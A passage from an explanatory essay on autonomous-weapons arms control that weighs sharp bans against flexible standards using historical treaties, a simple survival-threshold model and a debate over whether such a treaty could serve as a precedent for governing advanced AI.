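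Washington and Beijing reached this agreement during a period of intense rivalry, so countries that distrust each other can still agree on some limits. The agreement is much weaker evidence that either would accept a similar rule for drones, because neither had to give up anything it wanted.

### Whether a sharp rule survives better

Scharre and Lamberth found that complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. They count the bans on blinding lasers, exploding bullets and chemical weapons among the successes. The failures include the limits on submarines and on bombing cities, which permitted some attacks but not others. They think ambiguous agreements risk leading step by step to widespread use.

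The mine and cluster munition treaties begin with a promise never to use the weapon "under any circumstances", then put the exceptions into the definition of the weapon. A treaty on autonomous weapons could likewise ban them completely but define them to exclude missile defence. This would be easier to explain to the public, but an army that wanted more freedom would argue about the definition.

The historical pattern is also hard to interpret. Governments tend to accept complete bans on weapons they do not much want, so those bans might have lasted even with vaguer wording. The blinding laser ban, for example, took little away from armies because they may still dazzle an enemy temporarily. Many clear bans on very useful weapons would help show whether clear wording or low demand makes bans last, but there are few. One was Pope Innocent II's 1139 ban on using crossbows against Christians,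 and crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the century.

The AI researchers Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues therefore consider a ban unrealistic. They argue that the weapons governments ban tend to be both inhumane and ineffective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. They would prefer that nobody had developed autonomous weapons, but think the weapons are now too useful for a ban to win enough support. They suggest limits on use, development and the degree of autonomy, so that these weapons add to human-operated ones without replacing them.

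Wallach and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, have both defended a prohibition. Russell emphasises scale, because one person could launch a huge number of small weapons without an army to operate them. Aguirre made a rough estimate of what such an attack would cost. If a small killer drone costs $100 and half of them work, each death costs $200, or $400 if delivery doubles the cost, so killing 100,000 people would cost $40 million. The estimate ignores defences, and nobody has carried out an attack on anything like this scale. But it gives a good reason to treat weapons that target people differently from weapons that target tanks, even if they use the same software.

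Wallach supported a ban, but he thought governments should first agree on the moral principle and then work through the difficult cases, rather than start with a bright line. Anyone who wanted an exception would have to justify it. He wanted to avoid years of argument over the definition of autonomy. His approach could help create a stigma, which was important in limiting the use of gas, but two armies that accepted only the principle would still not know what to expect from each other.

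A sharp rule can also do harm when it fails. An army that would lose too much by obeying it will break it early, and the other side may decide that the whole agreement no longer holds. A flexible standard can survive a careless strike. Blanchard also argues against treating a binding ban as the only worthwhile result. He reports that some policymakers value political declarations and legal guidance because these can influence behaviour and prepare the way for stricter law, while others fear that modest steps will prevent better ones.

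The choice depends partly on how likely the sharp rule is to survive. Let it prevent H unlawful deaths if it holds, and let a flexible standard prevent h. If the sharp rule fails, it prevents none and also causes d additional deaths by discrediting other limits. With a probability q that it holds, the sharp rule is better when

qH − (1 − q)d > h, or q > (h + d)/(H + d).

If H is 1,000, h is 200 and d is 300, the sharp rule needs a survival chance of more than 38%. If its failure would do no wider damage, the threshold falls to 20%. A ban on automatic nuclear launch would easily pass both thresholds, while a rule that a person must approve every strike might fail both in a war with heavy jamming.

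The wider damage may be limited. The ICRC intends its new rules to add to existing law, so if one were broken, the older duties to protect civilians would still apply. Sharp rules can also survive violations, as the ban on gas did after Italy used it in Ethiopia. But a rule is less likely to recover when major powers on both sides want to be free of it, as happened with the submarine rules.

Landmines provide evidence for each view. Governments first tried detailed restrictions in 1980 and tightened them in 1996, requiring fences, monitoring and limits on how long some mines stayed active. Most governments found this inadequate for anti-personnel mines and banned them in 1997. The number of victims then fell greatly, although several major military powers never joined. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they would leave the treaty because they feared a Russian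 attack, but they left openly and most members stayed. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that such partial success is still worthwhile because an imperfect agreement can reduce the harm to civilians.

### A precedent for governing AI

Aguirre also argued for an agreement because governments will eventually need to cooperate on far more powerful AI. In his view, autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can, raise many of the same problems: rivals are tempted to race, developers may lose control of systems they cannot predict, and governments keep important information secret. Most international bodies that deal with AI avoid military questions to make agreement easier, so governments get no practice with the issues that would matter most in a dangerous race. He thought autonomous weapons were the easiest place to start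 because they were unpopular and few interest groups were yet pushing for them.

A commenter on the post doubted that this would be useful practice. He gave at least a 30% chance that the first sufficiently powerful AI would come from efforts to do science or build profitable services, in which case a treaty about warfare might be the wrong tool. He also worried that a weapons treaty would use up goodwill that governments would later need for more important agreements. Aguirre replied that agreements usually make further ones easier, but that a treaty on powerful AI would matter more if governments had to choose.

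The commenter also objected that there may be no clear line between autonomous weapons and other weapons. He compared the problem to banning fake news from social networks, which sounds simple, but fake news is hard to define. He didn't think a human in the loop would solve the problem, since that person could just press "confirm" every time. He wanted campaigners to write a workable proposal before they began campaigning. Aguirre agreed that drawing the line would be hard, but said that experts with different views had come up with many good ideas when they met to discuss it.

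Reports from Gaza support the doubts about human approval, but the claim that no clear line exists now looks too strong. The Geneva report separates a group of targets that people have picked from a category that a machine searches for, and the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people is clearer still. Neither existed in this form when the two men argued in 2020. Political agreement has become harder since then, because armies at war want these weapons and a growing industry sells them.

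The precedent could also work against Aguirre's hopes. If governments signed a firm agreement on autonomous weapons and then abandoned it in the next major war, negotiators on advanced AI would have good reason to doubt each other's promises. A narrower rule that armies obeyed, such as the ban on weapons that hunt people, would probably be a more useful precedent for them than a broad one that failed.
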